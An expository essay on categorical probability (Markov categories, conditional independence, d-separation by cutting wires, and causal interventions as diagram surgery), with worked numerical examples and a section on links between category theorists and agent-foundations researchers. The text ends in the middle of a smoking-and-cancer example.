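# What categorical probability offers formal theories of abstraction and agency

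## Probability written as processes that compose

Categorical probability is a branch of mathematics that studies how random processes combine. Processes can run one after another or side by side, with inputs copied or outputs discarded. The field starts from these processes and a short list of equations between them, and uses them to rebuild independence, conditioning and much else. Textbook probability starts instead from a space of outcomes and a measure that assigns a number to each event. The name comes from category theory, the general study of objects and the composable arrows between them. In categorical probability, the objects are variables and the arrows are random processes.

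Agent foundations is a smaller and much less settled field. Its researchers want to define mathematically what an agent is, what goals and beliefs are, and what makes a coarse description a good abstraction of a detailed one. Many of them entered the field because they were worried about advanced AI, though the questions apply equally to a thermostat or a company. Some hope that categorical probability is the language they need. Judging whether it is requires some knowledge of that language, a fair amount of which can be shown with two small tables of numbers.

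### Kernels

A kernel, which many authors call a channel, is a rule that gives a probability distribution over outputs for each input. Between finite sets, a kernel is a stochastic matrix with one column per input and one row per output, where each column sums to 1. *Introduction to Categorical Probability* (Boduroğlu, McNeely and Wittrock, 2024) explains the subject with a lawn sprinkler whose owner doesn't know what makes it switch on. In the simpler version used here, the sky affects the soil through a kernel f, and the soil affects the sprinkler through a kernel g.

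```
f : sky → soil               g : soil → sprinkler

        sunny   rainy                dry    wet
 dry     0.8     0            on     0.9    0
 wet     0.2     1            off    0.1    1
```

To get from sky to sprinkler, add up over the states of the soil in between. On a sunny day the sprinkler comes on with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.72, and stays off with probability 0.1 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.28. On a rainy day the soil is certainly wet and the sprinkler certainly off. This is matrix multiplication:

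```
g∘f : sky → sprinkler

        sunny   rainy
 on      0.72    0
 off     0.28    1
```

The general rule, the Chapman–Kolmogorov equation, reads (g∘f)(z|x) = Σ g(z|y) f(y|x), with the sum running over y. As a string diagram, where wires are variables and boxes are processes, the same calculation looks like this:

```
 sky ────[ f ]──── soil ────[ g ]──── sprinkler
```

Joining two boxes by a wire means multiplying their matrices. Drawing two boxes one above the other, with no wire between them, means running them independently, so their probabilities multiply. A probability distribution is a box with no input. If 60% of days are sunny, the distribution p is the column (0.6, 0.4), and feeding it into f gives dry soil with probability 0.48 and wet soil with probability 0.52.

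String diagrams can be used to prove equations between composite processes. *Disintegration and Bayesian Inversion via String Diagrams* (Cho and Jacobs, 2017) relies on a known theorem about symmetric monoidal categories, which are collections of processes that compose in sequence and in parallel, with wires free to cross. By this theorem, an equation between two composites follows from the axioms of such categories exactly when one diagram can be redrawn as the other without cutting or rejoining anything.

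### Copying and discarding

Probability requires a way to copy values, as well as to compose processes in sequence and in parallel. Describing the soil together with the sky that produced it, for example, uses the value of the sky twice, once as an output and once as the input to f. A Markov category is a collection of objects and processes that compose in sequence and in parallel, in which every object has a copying process and a discarding process. These satisfy a few intuitive equations. Copying and then discarding one copy changes nothing, and neither does swapping the copies. To make three copies, one can copy either of the first two again and get the same result. Copying or discarding a pair means copying or discarding each member.

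One more equation makes running a process and discarding its output the same as discarding its input. In FinStoch, the Markov category of finite sets and stochastic matrices, discarding is a row of ones. Multiplying this row by the matrix f of a process gives another row of ones precisely because each column of f sums to 1, so the equation expresses the normalisation of probability. The copying matrix for the sky has a 1 in the row (sunny, sunny) of the sunny column, a 1 in the row (rainy, rainy) of the rainy column, and zeros elsewhere.

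Several people arrived at roughly this definition, not all of them aware of the others. Fritz and Liang (2022), in *Free gs-monoidal categories and free Markov categories*, trace it to Fabio Gadducci's 1996 computer science thesis, which omitted the normalisation equation, and to 1999 work by Peter Golubtsov, who was already thinking of statistics. Fong (2013), in *Causal Theories*, a master's thesis from 2012, used such categories for causal networks without quite defining them. Cho and Jacobs stated the definition explicitly, under the name "affine CD-categories" (for copy/discard), in a paper published in a journal in 2019. The name "Markov category" comes from Fritz (2019), in *A synthetic approach to Markov kernels*, published in 2020. That paper also proves abstract versions of classical theorems about sufficient statistics, which are summaries of data that lose nothing relevant to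 an unknown parameter.

With a copy available, the joint distribution of sky and soil becomes a diagram, in which the dot stands for copying:

```
               ┌───────────── sky
 [ p ]── sky ──●
               └────[ f ]──── soil

            dry     wet
 sunny      0.48    0.12
 rainy      0       0.40
```

A marginal is what remains after one wire goes to the discarding process. Here, summing each row gives the marginal for the sky (0.6, 0.4), and summing each column gives the marginal for the soil (0.48, 0.52). The marginals do not determine the joint distribution. If sky and soil were independent with these marginals, sunny-and-dry would have probability 0.6 × 0.48 = 0.288 instead of 0.48. Fritz points out that in a cartesian category, such as that of ordinary sets and functions, two marginals always determine the joint, which is why these categories are uninteresting as models of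 chance.

Copying also yields a definition of determinism that never mentions numbers. A process is deterministic if running it and copying the output equals copying the input and running it twice:

```
               ┌── soil               ┌──[ f ]── soil
 sky ──[ f ]───●          =    sky ───●
               └── soil               └──[ f ]── soil
```

The garden's f does not satisfy the equation. On a sunny day, the left side gives (dry, dry) with probability 0.8 and (wet, wet) with probability 0.2. The right side gives (dry, dry) with probability 0.64, (wet, wet) with 0.04, and each mixed pair with 0.16. The two sides agree only if every entry of the matrix equals its own square, which means every entry is 0 or 1. The deterministic processes in FinStoch are therefore exactly the ordinary functions.

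Conditioning reverses the construction of the joint distribution. Cho and Jacobs summarize this as "joint = conditional · marginal". A conditional of a joint distribution on X and Y is a process from X to Y that gives back the joint distribution when we draw a value from the X-marginal, keep one copy and feed another to the process. In FinStoch, dividing 0.48 by 0.60 recovers the 0.8 probability of dry soil given a sunny sky. A stronger version of the axiom allows a further input a, so that p(x,y|a) = p(x|y,a) · p(y|a). Conditionals in this sense exist for finite sets, Gaussian variables and standard Borel spaces, which cover most continuous probability. They can fail to exist on arbitrary measurable spaces, so having them is an extra property that the definition of a Markov category does not require.

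Bayesian inversion is conditioning in the other direction. Start from a distribution p on X and a process f from X to Y, form the joint distribution, and take the conditional from Y back to X. As Cho and Jacobs define it, an inversion of f with respect to p is any process d that satisfies

```
          ┌────────── sky                          ┌──[ d ]── sky
 [ p ]────●                  =    [ p ]──[ f ]─────●
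          └──[ f ]─── soil                         └───────── soil
```

For finite sets, Bayesian inversion is Bayes' formula: d(x|y) = f(y|x) p(x) / Σ f(y|x′) p(x′), with the sum running over x′. If the soil is dry, the sky must have been sunny. If the soil is wet, the sky was sunny with probability 0.12 / 0.52, about 0.23, and rainy with probability about 0.77. The inversion depends on p as well as f, and it is not always unique. In a place where it rains every day, the soil is never dry, so any distribution over the sky's state is a valid inversion for dry soil. Cho and Jacobs handle this by using diagrams to define when two processes are equal except on inputs that never occur.

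### Possibility without probability

Almost nothing above depended on the entries being probabilities. We can replace every positive entry of the two garden matrices with 1, read 1 as "possible" and 0 as "impossible", and calculate with the rule 1 + 1 = 1. A sunny sky can then lead to dry or wet soil, and a rainy sky only to wet soil. The sprinkler can be on or off when the soil is dry, but only off when it is wet. Composing the two matrices shows that the sprinkler can be on or off under a sunny sky, but only off under a rainy one. On a sunny day, both dry and wet soil can lead to "off", but it is still one possible outcome, which is why 1 + 1 = 1.

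These processes form Rel+, the Markov category of sets and relations that allow at least one output per input. Fritz calls the finite version FinSetMulti. The requirement of at least one output replaces FinStoch's requirement that columns sum to 1. The determinism test still works. Copying the soil after a sunny day gives the two pairs (dry, dry) and (wet, wet), while running f on two copies of "sunny" gives all four pairs, so f fails. The processes that pass are again the functions. Inversion also works with the same diagrams, so someone who knows only what can happen can still reason from effects back to causes. If either sky is possible to begin with, wet soil leaves both possible and dry soil leaves only sunny.

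### Causal models as functors

The arrow from sky to soil has so far been only a matrix. Causal modelling adds a claim about what produces what, and it usually does so with a directed acyclic graph: a finite set of nodes joined by arrows, such that no path of arrows leads back to where it began. Fong's example concerns food. Whether a person likes a food and whether it is nutritious both affect whether the person chooses to eat it, and neither affects the other:

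```
 liked ────▶ eaten ◀──── nutritious
```

A Bayesian network is such a graph with a joint distribution that factorises along it, meaning that the joint probability is the product, over all nodes, of the probability of each node given its parents. In Fong's numbers a food is liked with probability 0.6 and nutritious with probability 0.4. The chance that the person eats it is 1 if it is both, 0.5 if it is only liked, 0.375 if it is only nutritious and 0 if it is neither. So a liked, nutritious food that the person eats has probability 0.6 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.24. As a string diagram, with one box for each node:

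```
 [ a ]───●───────────────── liked
         └───┐
           [ c ]─────────── eaten
         ┌───┘
 [ b ]───●───────────────── nutritious
```

The network is causal if its arrows stand for direct causes. It can then also be used to predict the effects of interventions, where someone sets a variable from outside. The joint distribution alone does not determine this causal reading. The garden table factorises equally well as sky first and soil second, using f, or as soil first and sky second, using the inversion d, but only the first matches the causal order in a garden. Fong notes that a distribution has many factorisations, and that the graph picks out the one to which people attach causal significance.

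Category theory separates the shape of such a model from its numbers, and the tool for this is the functor. A functor is a translation from one category to another that preserves composition. The move from probabilities to possibilities was already an example. Call it S:

```
 FinStoch     sky ────f────▶ soil ────g────▶ sprinkler
               │              │                 │
               S              S                 S
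               ▼              ▼                 ▼
 Rel+         sky ───S(f)──▶ soil ───S(g)──▶ sprinkler
```

We can turn each matrix into a relation by keeping only the information about which entries are positive. Composing these relations gives the same result as multiplying the matrices first and then turning the product into a relation, because a sum of non-negative numbers is positive exactly when at least one of its terms is.

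A natural transformation compares two functors F and G that start from the same category. It is a family of maps, one for each object, under which translating first or processing first gives the same result:

```
 F(X) ────F(h)────▶ F(Y)
  │                  │
 t(X)               t(Y)
  ▼                  ▼
 G(X) ────G(h)────▶ G(Y)
```

Suppose h is "one day passes", F describes the weather as sunny, cloudy or rainy, G describes it as fair or rainy, and t maps both sunny and cloudy to fair. The square commutes only if rain is equally likely after a sunny day and after a cloudy one. The report later uses squares of this kind to define abstraction.

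A free Markov category describes the shape of a causal model. It consists of every string diagram that can be drawn with a chosen set of boxes, such as a, b and c above, plus copying and discarding. The only equations that hold in it are those that hold in every Markov category. Fritz and Klingler (2022), in *The d-separation criterion in Categorical Probability*, compare it to the circuits that can be built from a kit of components. A causal model is a functor out of this category that preserves copying and discarding. The functor is determined by a set for each wire and a kernel for each box. A distribution p fits a causal structure φ when some such functor F gives p = F(φ).

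For the food network, the functor into FinStoch is just Fong's table of probabilities. The same shape also has models in Rel+, where six of the eight combinations are possible. The two excluded combinations are refusing a food that is liked and nutritious, and eating one that is disliked and unhealthy. The shape also has models in ordinary sets, where every mechanism is a function. Fong's thesis considered all three kinds of model. Its category was slightly more permissive than a free Markov category because it lacked the rule that discarding all of a box's outputs removes the box.

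Diagrams can also express some things that graphs express only through workarounds. Fritz and Klingler list wires that enter from outside and have no distribution of their own, boxes with several outputs, and boxes that appear more than once. The diagram of a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent acting step by step in a changing environment, chains copies of a single box that takes the current state and action to the next state. The chain does not specify what makes the source of the actions an agent.

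### Two communities meet

Agent foundations is concerned with that last matter. In a March 2026 discussion on a category theorists' chat server, started by a user called Moby-Dick (2026), Jonty Male described the field as "trying to get the right definitions of things like 'agents' and 'concepts'" and said it increasingly uses tools from applied category theory. Alex Altair's essay *Agent foundations* compares the project to early computer science. Once people had a definition of computation that captured what they wanted to engineer, they could make progress on important questions without checking back against the physical world. If agency resembles computation in this respect, most of the work is finding the definition. Not everyone accepts the premise. The forum essay *We are confused about agency* treats its own title as a slogan that people usually offer as a reason to delay AI until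 they have done certain mathematics, and calls it "a common membership signal" in the research culture around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

Conversations between MIRI researchers and the Topos Institute, a centre for applied category theory, led to an online summit in May 2021. Topos Institute's *Finding the Right Abstractions* (2021) announces the summit as a "hammer and nail situation", because category theorists had tools for building abstractions and AI safety researchers felt a need for good ones. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $50,000 to convene it, according to the slides for one of the talks, *Cultivating Strategies* (Spivak, 2021). Scott Garrabrant spoke on finite factored sets, John Wentworth on abstraction as information that stays relevant far away, and Toby St. Clere Smithe on how systems might find their own abstractions.

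Hirsh, a category theorist and the summit's official recorder, lists the questions that each side brought in *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary*. "What is abstraction?" and "What is a model?" came from AI safety, while "What is control?" and "What is a thing?" came from category theory. The two sets of questions did not fit together well in conversation. When a safety researcher spoke of controlling AI, a category theorist asked whether the thermostat controls the room's temperature or the temperature controls the thermostat. Hirsh sympathised with the category theorists but could see that this frustrated people with a problem to solve. In most of the conversations he witnessed, he heard no explicit attempt to move from analysing concepts to supplying tools.

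The two communities nonetheless stayed in contact. Di Lavore and Román (2023), in *What made the FRA workshop structure successful?*, describe a second event, "Finding the Right Abstractions for Healthy Systems", with 24 researchers drawn mainly from those communities. They valued category theory there because a proposed structure can be checked against a definition, and its proposer may have to change position if it fails. At a related workshop on mathematical boundaries in April 2024, Nathaniel Virgo gave a morning lecture on the good regulator theorem, a result about controllers and models (Topos Institute, *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries*, 2024). A small group spent that afternoon writing down every key word and symbol from the talk to work out what Virgo cared about.

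### What would count as progress

Hirsh's report also gives the plainest version of the hopeful case, which is that agency, intelligence and control "have not yet been abstracted well mathematically" and that category theory seems "particularly well suited" to the job because it has given insight into other structures that numbers describe badly. This argument relies on category theory's record in other parts of mathematics, and it leaves open whether agency is that sort of structure.

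Cook (2019), in *Category theory for data science*, is cautiously optimistic about the subject but "skeptical of most claims to have found useful applications". Cook repeats Colin McLarty's joke that Serre made concise tools which Grothendieck's circle "simplified into thousands of pages of category theory", but concedes that Grothendieck put the recast tools to good use. Boduroğlu and colleagues open their introduction by asking when it is appropriate "to completely reinvent the wheel". They answer that categorical tools work alongside traditional probability and cover kinds of uncertainty that it handles poorly.

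Cho and Jacobs supply a good specimen of what the doubters have in mind. They take a textbook table of 14 days of weather, with a note of whether people played outside on each, extract kernels from it, and invert them to predict play on a sunny, cool, humid and windy day. The answer is 0.205, and the textbook had already got 20.5% without any categories. As an illustration this is fine, and it would be alarming if the numbers had differed. It is still a known result in new notation. Three questions help to tell such cases from the more interesting ones:

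1. Does the categorical version prove something in a setting that earlier theory did not cover?
2. Does it expose a distinction or an error that people had missed?
3. Does it decide a question about abstraction or agency?

The advantage Fritz emphasizes most is new coverage, since a theorem proved once from the axioms holds for finite sets, Gaussian variables, stochastic processes and relations alike. But Fritz and Liang say in a footnote that, for the most part, nobody has yet worked out what the general theorems mean in the less familiar categories. A theorem that covers Rel+ in principle is more useful once someone has stated what it means there and checked that it is not trivial.

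In FinStoch, a process is deterministic exactly when it is given by a function, but Fritz shows that this equivalence fails for measurable spaces in general. The counterexample is an uncountable set whose only events are its countable subsets, which have probability 0, and their complements, which have probability 1. Since every event has probability 0 or 1, the distribution is deterministic by the copying test, but it does not correspond to any point of the set, so no function gives it. The equivalence does hold for standard Borel spaces, and Fritz counts the example as evidence that the category of all measurable spaces is the wrong setting for probability.

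The question about agency is the hardest to answer with a yes, because a theorem can hold in many new settings and still only concern kernels in which one wire is labelled "agent". A theorem can settle a disputed question only if someone has said beforehand what the question is and which answer the theorem would rule out. Hirsh ended the 2021 report by proposing a sequel, "Testing the Right Abstractions", at which both fields would apply the candidates and "figure out whether any of them are good for the job".

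## Conditional independence and d-separation

Two variables are independent if learning the value of one gives no information about the other. They are conditionally independent given a third variable if this holds for someone who already knows the third. Statisticians had a well-developed theory of conditional independence, and a graphical method for deriving it from a causal model, before category theorists began to study it. Conditional independence is therefore a demanding test for the categorical version, which has to improve on tools that already worked.

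For finite variables, X and Y are conditionally independent given W, written X ⊥ Y | W, if P(x,y|w) = P(x|w) · P(y|w) for every value w that can occur. In the garden, sky and sprinkler are dependent, since the sprinkler comes on during 72% of sunny days and never on rainy ones. They are independent given the soil, because the kernel g takes only the soil as input.

Conditional independence obeys four rules, known as the semigraphoid rules:

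```
symmetry        X ⊥ Y | W                      implies  Y ⊥ X | W
decomposition   (X₁,X₂) ⊥ Y | W                implies  X₁ ⊥ Y | W
weak union      (X₁,X₂) ⊥ Y | W                implies  X₁ ⊥ Y | (W,X₂)
contraction     X ⊥ Z | W and X ⊥ Y | (W,Z)    imply    X ⊥ (Y,Z) | W
```

The rules do not let us infer X ⊥ (Y,Z) from X ⊥ Y and X ⊥ Z. For example, suppose X and Y are independent fair coins that land 0 or 1, and Z = X xor Y, which is 0 if the coins match and 1 if they differ. Then X is independent of Y and of Z separately, but Y and Z together determine X.

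```
 X   Y   Z    probability
 0   0   0       1/4
 0   1   1       1/4
 1   0   1       1/4
 1   1   0       1/4
```

Any two of the three columns contain all four combinations equally often, so any two of the variables are independent. But any two also determine the third. Given Z = 0, the pair (X, Y) = (0, 0) has probability 1/2, where independence would require 1/4. So X ⊥ Y | Z fails, and contraction does not apply. The same table describes a one-bit cipher, with X as the message, Y as a secret key and Z as the transmitted bit. An eavesdropper who sees only Z learns nothing about X, while a recipient who also has Y can recover X exactly.

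### Reading independence off a graph

Judea Pearl's d-separation is a test for which conditional independences a causal graph guarantees. It rests on three small patterns:

```
 chain        X ──▶ Z ──▶ Y
 fork         X ◀── Z ──▶ Y
 collider     X ──▶ Z ◀── Y
```

In a chain or a fork, X and Y are usually dependent, and conditioning on Z makes them independent. The garden is a chain, and two gardens under one sky would be a fork. In a collider, X and Y are independent, but conditioning on Z usually makes them dependent, as in the coin example. Fong's food network is also a collider. Whether the person likes a food is independent of whether it is nutritious, but among the foods they eat, they like every unhealthy one and only 80% of the nutritious ones (0.24 out of 0.30).

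In larger graphs, d-separation depends on the paths between two nodes, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A set of nodes S blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle node is in S, or a collider where neither the middle node nor any of its descendants is in S. S d-separates X from Y if it blocks every path between them. Descendants matter because they can carry information about the collider's middle node. If a friend who is right 90% of the time reports whether the coins matched, the report alone makes X informative about Y.

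The classical theorem is that a distribution factorises along a graph if and only if every d-separation in the graph gives a conditional independence in the distribution. Pearl's do-calculus, a set of rules for predicting the effects of interventions, uses d-separation to decide when each rule applies.

A distribution can have independences that its graph does not guarantee. The coin graph has an arrow from X to Z, but X ⊥ Z still holds because Y is fair. If Y landed 1 in 90% of tosses, seeing X = 0 would make Z = 1 very likely. Work on factored spaces, discussed later, concerns independences that hold whatever the probabilities are.

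### Independence as a factorisation

Fritz defines conditional independence without mentioning numbers. A distribution on X, W and Y displays X ⊥ Y | W if there are processes φ, f and g such that the distribution equals this composite:

```
               ┌──[ f ]── X
 [ φ ]── W ────●───────── W
               └──[ g ]── Y
```

Discarding X and Y leaves φ, so φ must be the marginal on W. Discarding only Y shows that f must be a conditional of X given W, and discarding only X shows that g must be a conditional of Y given W. In FinStoch, this definition reduces to the ordinary one. Cho and Jacobs gave an equivalent definition for categories in which conditionals always exist. Fritz's main addition is a definition that makes sense without that assumption.

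In the coin example, let W be Z. Then φ is a fair coin, and f and g must each produce a fair coin whatever the value of Z. The composite assigns probability 1/8 to each of the eight triples. The actual distribution assigns 1/4 to each of four triples and 0 to the rest, so the factorisation fails.

A distribution has only outputs. A general kernel also has inputs, and an input comes with no distribution, so the definition above doesn't cover it. This is why Fritz finds that one notion splits into several:

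| What is independent | Rules that Fritz proves |
|---|---|
| Outputs X and Y, given output W (no inputs) | All four, but weak union needs conditionals |
| Outputs X and Y, given input A | Symmetry and decomposition |
| Outputs X and Y, given output W and input A | All four, but weak union needs conditionals |
| Output Y and input A, given output X | Decomposition of Y and contraction, plus weak union if conditionals exist |

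Statisticians routinely use the kind of independence in the last row, although it looks odd. Suppose we toss a coin of unknown bias A ten times, and let X be the number of heads and Y the exact sequence. Given three heads, all 120 possible sequences are equally likely whatever the bias. The same holds for any number of heads, so Y is independent of A given X, which makes X a sufficient statistic for A. This doesn't require a probability distribution over biases, which many statisticians would refuse to supply. Symmetry isn't defined here because swapping A and Y would put an input where the definition requires an output.

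Weak union needs conditionals because its conclusion requires a box that produces X₁ from X₂ and W. The premise only provides a box that produces X₁ and X₂ together from W, and getting the required box from it takes a conditional.

Ordinary notation hides these distinctions, so drawing them is a modest gain. Fritz suggests that they may clarify Philip Dawid's account of conditional independence in statistics, where different notions seem to share one name. Milan Studený found a further rule, beyond the four, that conditional independence obeys in ordinary probability, and Fritz leaves open whether it holds in Markov categories. Fritz also could not recover the definition most probabilists use, which relies on conditional expectations, on arbitrary measurable spaces.

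### Cutting the wires

Rob Spekkens pointed out to Fritz that all of these definitions share a feature. If we remove the wires on which we are conditioning, the diagram falls apart, and the pieces are the things that are conditionally independent. Fritz and Klingler turn this observation into a replacement for Pearl's test. To find out whether a set S of outputs separates X from Y in a string diagram:

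1. Marginalise. Discard every output other than X, Y and those in S. Any box whose outputs all go to discarding disappears, which may make further boxes disappear.
2. Cut. Remove every wire in S, including all its branches, but leave the boxes in place.
3. Check whether any route through the remaining wires and boxes still joins X to Y.

In a chain or a fork, cutting the middle wire leaves X and Y in separate pieces. The coins have this diagram:

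```
 [ coin ]───●────────────── X
            └───┐
             [ xor ]─────── Z
            ┌───┘
 [ coin ]───●────────────── Y
```

Suppose first that S is empty. We discard Z, the xor box has no other output, and so it disappears:

```
 [ coin ]────────────────── X

 [ coin ]────────────────── Y
```

The diagram has fallen apart, so X ⊥ Y. Now let S contain Z. There is nothing to discard, and cutting Z removes only the wire that leaves the xor box:

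```
 [ coin ]───●────────────── X
            └───┐
             [ xor ]
            ┌───┘
 [ coin ]───●────────────── Y
```

X and Y are still connected through the box, so the test does not establish that they are independent. This result depends on the difference between cutting a wire and discarding it. In a Markov category, the normalisation rule would delete a box with no outputs, so the cut diagram has to be drawn in Gadducci's more permissive kind of category, which lacks that rule.

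This criterion needs no separate clause about descendants. If a fourth box turns Z into the friend's unreliable report, and we condition on the report alone, we discard Z as an output. But the xor box stays in the diagram because it still feeds the report, so the coins remain connected.

Fritz and Klingler prove that their test agrees with Pearl's on every directed acyclic graph. Their test is easier to remember than Pearl's, but a fairer comparison is with another classical test that already used disconnection. That test deletes irrelevant variables, joins any two parents that share a child, removes the conditioning nodes and checks what is still connected. String diagrams don't need the step of joining parents, because a box already joins its inputs.

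### The theorem and what it assumes

The main theorem concerns a causal model φ and a process p, which may be a distribution or a kernel with inputs. It makes three assumptions:

- p belongs to a Markov category with conditionals.
- Every wire in φ is an output exactly once, so there are no hidden variables.
- Every box in φ appears only once.

Then three statements are equivalent: (1) the process p fits φ, meaning that some choice of processes for the boxes yields p; (2) every separation in φ gives a conditional independence in p (the global Markov property); and (3) the outputs of each box are independent of everything not downstream of them, given the box's inputs (the local Markov property). For kernels with inputs, Fritz and Klingler use an asymmetric form of X ⊥ Y | Z, in which X may depend only on Z, but Y may also depend on the overall inputs.

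In the coin example, the local property requires X ⊥ Y for the two coin boxes. For the xor box it requires only that a conditional exists, because no variables remain besides the box's inputs and output. So a distribution on three variables fits the collider exactly when X ⊥ Y, which holds for the coins. Their distribution also fits a collider with X or Y in the middle, so we can't use the theorem to determine which variable someone computed from the other two. But the theorem rules out a chain or fork with Z in the middle, since either would require X ⊥ Y | Z.

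Only the step from "p fits φ" to the global Markov property relies on the category having conditionals. The reverse step works in any Markov category, though the independences it starts from imply that certain conditionals exist. Its proof removes the last box from the diagram, uses the local property to find a process for that box, and repeats this on the remaining diagram. *The Aldous–Hoover Theorem in Categorical Probability* (2024) adds an ordered variant, in which a timing function determines the one independence to check for each box.

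With hidden variables or repeated boxes, the theorem holds in only one direction. A separation still implies an independence, but the independences no longer guarantee that p fits. This problem is familiar from hidden common causes, where Bell's inequalities in physics are a famous example of constraints that no list of independences captures. Fritz and Klingler leave open whether the theorem extends to repeated boxes, but it would need an extra condition. If the same box appears twice, once for each of two coins, both coins must have the same bias, but a fair coin and a biased one are just as independent as two fair ones. This matters for models of agency because a Markov decision process uses the same transition box at every step, so checking independences would not reveal whether the environment's rule had changed halfway through.

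### Old theorem, new settings

Some of the cases the theorem covers had already been proved. In a two-page abstract from July 2022, Fritz and Klingler announced what they believed was "the first proof of a d-separation criterion for continuous variables", but the attached paper already credited earlier proofs, first for variables with densities and then for all standard Borel spaces. Their contribution for these variables is a single argument that also covers finite and Gaussian ones.

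The theorem also covers boxes with several outputs, which graphs can represent only through workarounds. Suppose one box produces Z₁ and Z₂ together, X depends only on Z₁, and Y depends only on Z₂. The theorem reduces this structure to two conditions, X ⊥ (Y,Z₂) | Z₁ and Y ⊥ (X,Z₁) | Z₂. If we observe that X always equals Z₂ and Y always equals Z₁, this structure is possible only if Z₁ and Z₂ determine each other.

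The clearest extension is to models that specify only which outcomes are possible, not how probable they are. Fritz and Klingler show that the finite version of Rel+, the category of such models, has conditionals, so the whole theorem applies there. As before, the coins X and Y are independent, since all four combinations are possible. Given Z = 0, they are dependent, since either coin can be 0 or 1 but the pair (0,1) is impossible.

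Conditional independence has a practical reading in database theory, which *A Categorical Approach to DIBI Models* (Gu, Bao and colleagues, 2024) discusses as join dependency. Suppose we treat the four possible rows of the coin table as a database. If we store columns X and Z in one table and columns Z and Y in another, then join the two tables on Z, the result has eight rows, four of them spurious. The join would return the original table exactly if X and Y were conditionally independent given Z.

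Variables that are independent as probabilities are always independent as possibilities, because the functor S preserves the factorisation. The converse is false. If rain left the soil dry 1% of the time, every combination of sky and soil would be possible, so the two would be independent as possibilities but still strongly dependent as probabilities.

For purely deterministic networks, the theorem comes close to restating the equations that define the network. In Fritz and Klingler's example, inputs a, b and c determine the outputs through z = g(c), x = h(a,z) and y = k(b,z). The independences to check are that z is a function of c, x of a and z, and y of b and z.

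### Sample spaces and logics of independence

Most textbooks treat random variables as functions on a sample space Ω, the set of possible outcomes. Kernels don't require Ω, and relating the two approaches is difficult partly because probabilists enlarge Ω whenever they need to. Tossing two coins has four possible outcomes and tossing three has eight, but adding the third coin shouldn't change any fact about the first two. Alex Simpson proposed working with a whole category of sample spaces, in which certain commuting squares count as "independent" and satisfy five axioms.

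Stein (2025), in *Random Variables, Conditional Independence and Categories of Abstract Sample Spaces*, builds such a category from any Markov category with conditionals. Its objects are spaces with a distribution. Its arrows are maps that preserve the distribution and are deterministic except on inputs of probability 0. For the coins, the relevant square is

```
   Ω ───────▶ (X,Z)
   │            │
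   ▼            ▼
 (Y,Z) ───────▶ Z
```

The square is independent exactly when X ⊥ Y | Z, which does not hold here. Stein's construction can always replace the top left corner with a space that makes the square independent. In this example, that space consists of the eight outcomes of three independent coin flips, each with probability 1/8.

Stein describes much of the paper as replicating Simpson's results in a more general setting. The construction recovers Simpson's examples from probability and possibility, and extends the theory to Gaussian variables. *Dagger categories of relations* (2025) shows how to get back from random variables to kernels. For standard Borel spaces, its main theorem identifies the category of joint distributions built from deterministic maps with the category of distribution-preserving kernels. This settles much about how the two formalisms relate, but it doesn't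 change what conditional independence means.

Gu and colleagues connect the diagrams to DIBI ("dependence and independence bunched implications"), a logic for reasoning about programs that use randomness. One of its connectives joins statements about separate parts of a system, and another allows the second statement to depend on the first. Earlier researchers had built one model of the logic for discrete probability and one for databases, checking the same long list of conditions each time. Gu and colleagues prove that every Markov category yields a model, so the logic also covers continuous probability. The DIBI formula for X ⊥ Y | W describes producing W first and then X and Y separately from it, and they prove that this formula matches Fritz's factorisation.

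In doing so they had to decide how to treat variables that an independence statement does not mention. In the coin example, X and Y are independent if we discard Z. If we keep Z, no diagram made of two unconnected halves can produce all three variables, because Z belongs to neither half. Gu and colleagues show that the stricter requirement, which keeps the extra variable, implies the looser one but not the reverse. In a Markov category with conditionals, the two requirements become equivalent if a further box, which for the coins is xor, may act after the two halves.

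## Interventions and the do-calculus

Conditional independence concerns what someone can learn by observing. When someone intervenes on a variable, its usual causes no longer act on it, and the outcome can differ from anything in the passive data. Suppose that half of a population is in good health (U = 1), that healthy people are more likely to take a vitamin (A = 1), and that both health and the vitamin affect whether someone is well a year later (B = 1):

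```
 P(U=1)        =  0.5
 P(A=1 | U)    =  0.2 + 0.6 U
 P(B=1 | A,U)  =  0.1 + 0.2 A + 0.6 U
```

Of the people who take the vitamin, 80% are in good health, so P(B=1 | A=1) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. If everyone had to take it, only half of the takers would be in good health, so P(B=1 | do(A=1)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. For people without the vitamin, the corresponding figures are 0.22 and 0.4. Takers are therefore 56 percentage points more likely to be well, but the vitamin contributes only 20 of those points, and confounding by U accounts for the other 36.

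### Surgery on a diagram

Jacobs, Kissinger and Zanasi (2018), in *Causal Inference by String Diagram Surgery*, represent an intervention as an operation on the string diagram. Remove the box that produces the variable, discard whatever used to enter it, and feed in a new value:

```
 the model

                ┌──[ a ]──●────────────── A
                │         └───┐
 [ coin ]── U ──●           [ b ]──────── B
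                └─────────────┘

 after setting A = 1

                   [ 1 ]──●────────────── A
                          └───┐
 [ coin ]── U ──┐           [ b ]──────── B
                └─────────────┘
```

The coin and the box b are the same in both diagrams. In the original, box a connects A to the coin, so learning that A = 1 raises the probability that b receives U = 1 to 0.8. After surgery, nothing connects A to the coin, so b receives U = 1 with probability 0.5. No box represents whoever sets A, which causes trouble in Newcomb's problem, where the chooser is part of the model.

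Strictly, the cut operation that Jacobs and colleagues define feeds in a uniformly random value instead of a chosen one. This describes a randomised trial, and the 0.6 is the result in the arm where A = 1. Cut is a functor from the category of diagrams to itself, so we can apply it before choosing any probabilities. *Causal models in string diagrams* (Lorenz and Tull, 2023) allows more general replacements, such as a policy that makes A depend on other variables.

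Surgery has to act on the diagram because the joint distribution doesn't determine the effect of an intervention. A model without U, in which only A affects B, with probabilities 0.78 and 0.22, gives the same distribution over A and B, but surgery on it gives 0.78 instead of 0.6.

### Computing an effect without a trial

An effect is identifiable if the causal graph and the available data determine it. If investigators record U, they can calculate the 0.6 by averaging 0.9 and 0.3 over the whole population. If they record only A and B and can't rule out a hidden U, the rival model shows that the effect is not identifiable.

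Sometimes an extra variable helps even though the confounder stays hidden. Jacobs and colleagues use Pearl's example of smoking, where a hidden factor may lead people both to smoke and to get cancer, but smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs:

```
 smoking ──▶ tar ──▶ cancer
    ▲                  ▲
    └───── hidden ─────┘
```

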